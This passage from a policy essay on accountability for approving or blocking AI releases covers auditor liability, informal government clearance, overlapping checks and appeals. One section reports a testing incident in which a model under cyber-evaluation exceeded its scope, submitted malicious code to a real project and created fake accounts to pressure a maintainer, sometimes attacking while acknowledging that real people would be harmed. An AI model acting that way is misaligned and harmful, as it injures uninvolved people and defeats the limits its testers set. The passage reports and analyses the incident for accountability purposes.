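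Legal liability could supply the missing penalty, but an invented example shows its limits when disasters are rare. Suppose an audit brings in $1 million in profit, and the developer will go elsewhere if the auditor objects. The auditor sees a 0.5% chance that the model will cause a disaster for which a court holds the auditor liable. However great the damage, the firm can't lose more than its $40 million in assets and insurance. The expected cost of staying silent is therefore $200,000, a fifth of the profit at stake. An inspector who had a 50% chance of discovering careless work and could impose a $3 million penalty would add $1.5 million to that expected cost, so staying silent would no longer be profitable.

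Some legal scholars favour strict liability for gatekeepers, because courts then don't have to decide how careful an auditor should have been. Langenbucher argues that strict liability would not suit AI. In accounting cases, courts have long worried about what the American judge Benjamin Cardozo called liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Firms might be unable to insure against such liability, or might order far more checks than the risk justifies.

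Strict liability can also favour careless clients. Suppose auditors had to pay for every disaster, a disaster cost $10 billion, and the yearly chance of one was 0.1% for a careful developer and 1% for a careless one. The expected yearly cost would be $10 million for the careful developer and $100 million for the careless one. An auditor that couldn't tell them apart would charge each the average, $55 million, so the careful developer would pay more than five times its own expected cost and the careless one just over half.

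Neither the United States nor Germany adopted strict liability after its major accounting scandal. After Wirecard, Germany raised the caps on auditors' liability to the companies that hired them and removed the caps for gross negligence, but gave investors no new right to sue. Langenbucher would also rely on structural rules for AI, including accreditation, independence, published testing methods and a committee at the client that can understand both the legal and the technical findings. These rules wouldn't compensate the hospital patients, but lawmakers could add ordinary negligence liability towards people who are physically injured, which would be narrower than strict liability and easier to insure.

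### If officials cleared it informally

In this version, the developer gives officials early access under a voluntary scheme. The officials see the same test result and ask by telephone for a stronger filter. The developer promises one, and nobody objects to the release.

After the attack, the officials can truthfully say that the developer decided to release the system, and the developer can truthfully reply that the government knew about the weakness and didn't object. The record may consist of telephone notes, a classified test score and an unpublished government framework. A congressional committee could question the officials, perhaps behind closed doors, but would have no written standard to judge them by.

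The families can still sue the developer. An informal clearance gives the developer no statutory protection, though it may cite the officials' silence as evidence that it took reasonable care. A suit against the government would probably fail under *Berkovitz*, since no law prescribed what officials had to check. The developer therefore remains liable for a decision that officials influenced, while the government has little legal reason to be careful. Officials can still punish the developer, for instance with a directive like the one against Fable 5.

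### When everyone relies on someone else's yes

A gate can involve several of these parties. In the hospital case, the auditor might accept the developer's test results, the regulator might accept the audit, and the developer might treat the approval as proof that its model was safe. Each has given its approval and can blame another if the decision was wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the parties must share responsibility for providing the information on which accountability depends, but left others to work out how to allocate responsibilities.

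The opposing argument is that several checks catch more errors than one. If a developer, an auditor and a regulator each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if the auditor and regulator merely accept the developer's conclusion, together they still miss 20%.

Checks can also weaken each other. Suppose a regulator working alone misses 10% of dangerous models. With an auditor to share the work, both might check less carefully. If each now misses 30%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair misses 9%, slightly less than the regulator did alone. If each misses 40%, the pair misses 16%, which is worse than the regulator alone. The pair does better only while each misses less than about 32%, the square root of 10%. Two teams that use the same flawed test will tend to make the same mistakes, so together they would miss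 more than these figures suggest.

Overlapping checks are worth having if each party does its own examination, uses a different method and has to answer for its own part, but they are harmful if each party mainly relies on the others. Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX had several layers of review, but important information about the new software did not get through them.

A written record can help keep the checks separate. The auditor could list which results it reproduced and which it took from the developer, and the regulator could list which of the audit's findings it checked itself. An investigator would then know who had checked a given result. Courts in some US states can also make any one responsible party pay the full damages and then recover the others' shares from them, so injured people don't lose money while the defendants blame one another.

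### When the test does the harm

Testing a model, like releasing it, can affect people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, while UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm but treats it as serious.

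According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice in such tests at the time. The safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organizations.

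The institute should answer first because it chose the test conditions and could have restricted the network. AISI itself writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute is part of a government department, whose minister must answer to Parliament. British law also lets people sue the government for negligence much as they would a private employer, although a maintainer who had lost only an afternoon would have little to claim.

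Anthropic also has something to explain, because it trained the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Although a tester can't correct these tendencies, it can prevent a model from reaching strangers.

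The institute and Anthropic published their analyses on the same day in October, so outsiders have a better record of this incident than of most, though each organization had an interest in how its own part looked. Before a risky test, the tester and the developer could agree in writing who controls the network, who can stop the run and who compensates outsiders. A private auditor would also need insurance to cover that compensation, since it has no government budget.

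### If the model was safe and someone blocked it

Now suppose the warning was a false alarm. The model would have helped thousands of hospitals find weaknesses in their computers, but someone refused to release it.

If the developer blocked its own model, nobody outside the company can appeal, because the hospitals have no right to a product that its maker decides not to sell. Staff can argue for release, and the chief executive can change the decision the next day. The company has a strong reason to reconsider because it loses the sales.

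A developer blocked by a regulator can usually ask for written reasons, appeal within the agency and then go to court. Judges tend to ask whether the agency followed the law and had a reasonable basis, and leave the technical judgement to the agency. Court review therefore protects developers better against arbitrary refusals than against honest mistakes. It can also be slow. If the model would bring its users $5 million of benefits a day, waiting 200 days for a correct decision costs them $1 billion. A quick second review by officials who had no part in the first might be worth more than a later court victory.

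A developer refused by a private auditor can often hire another, but this lets it shop for a lenient one. The EU AI Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions. Langenbucher notes that a body that withdraws a certificate must give reasons and act proportionately. Appealing to a separate panel is better than starting again with another auditor, because the panel sees the first auditor's objections.

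An informal block is the hardest to challenge, and Anthropic recovered Fable 5 by negotiating rather than going to court. A developer that agrees to delay a model at the government's request may have even less to challenge, because the delay was officially its own choice.

In all four arrangements, the developer is best able to challenge a refusal because it knows about the refusal and can afford lawyers. People whom a model might injure rarely learn that someone is about to approve it, and hospitals that might have benefited from a blocked model may not know what they lost. A regulator that expects appeals only from developers has a reason to approve doubtful cases, though fear of blame after a disaster gives it a reason to refuse them. Letting outside experts file objections before a decision would give the people at risk some say in it.

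| | Who explains a wrong clearance, and to whom | On what record | Main sanctions | What the injured can do | How to challenge a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-authorization | The chief executive, to the board, and later to investigators and courts | The company's own documents | Dismissal, fines and damages | Sue the developer | Only inside the company |
| Regulator's approval | The agency, to the legislature; the developer, to the agency | The application, test results and written reasons | Budget cuts or dismissals at the agency; withdrawal of the approval | Sue the developer unless the law protects it; sue the state if it skipped a required step | The developer can appeal within the agency and then in court |
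| Auditor's certificate | The auditor, to its client and its licensing body | Audit papers, usually confidential | Loss of the licence; damages where national law allows | Sue the developer; in some countries, also sue a negligent auditor | The developer can appeal where the law provides for it, or try another auditor |
| Informal intervention | Officials and the developer can each point to the other | Calls, letters and unpublished or classified papers | Political criticism for officials; damages or new restrictions for the developer | Sue the developer; a claim against the government would probably fail | The developer can negotiate; courts may offer little help |
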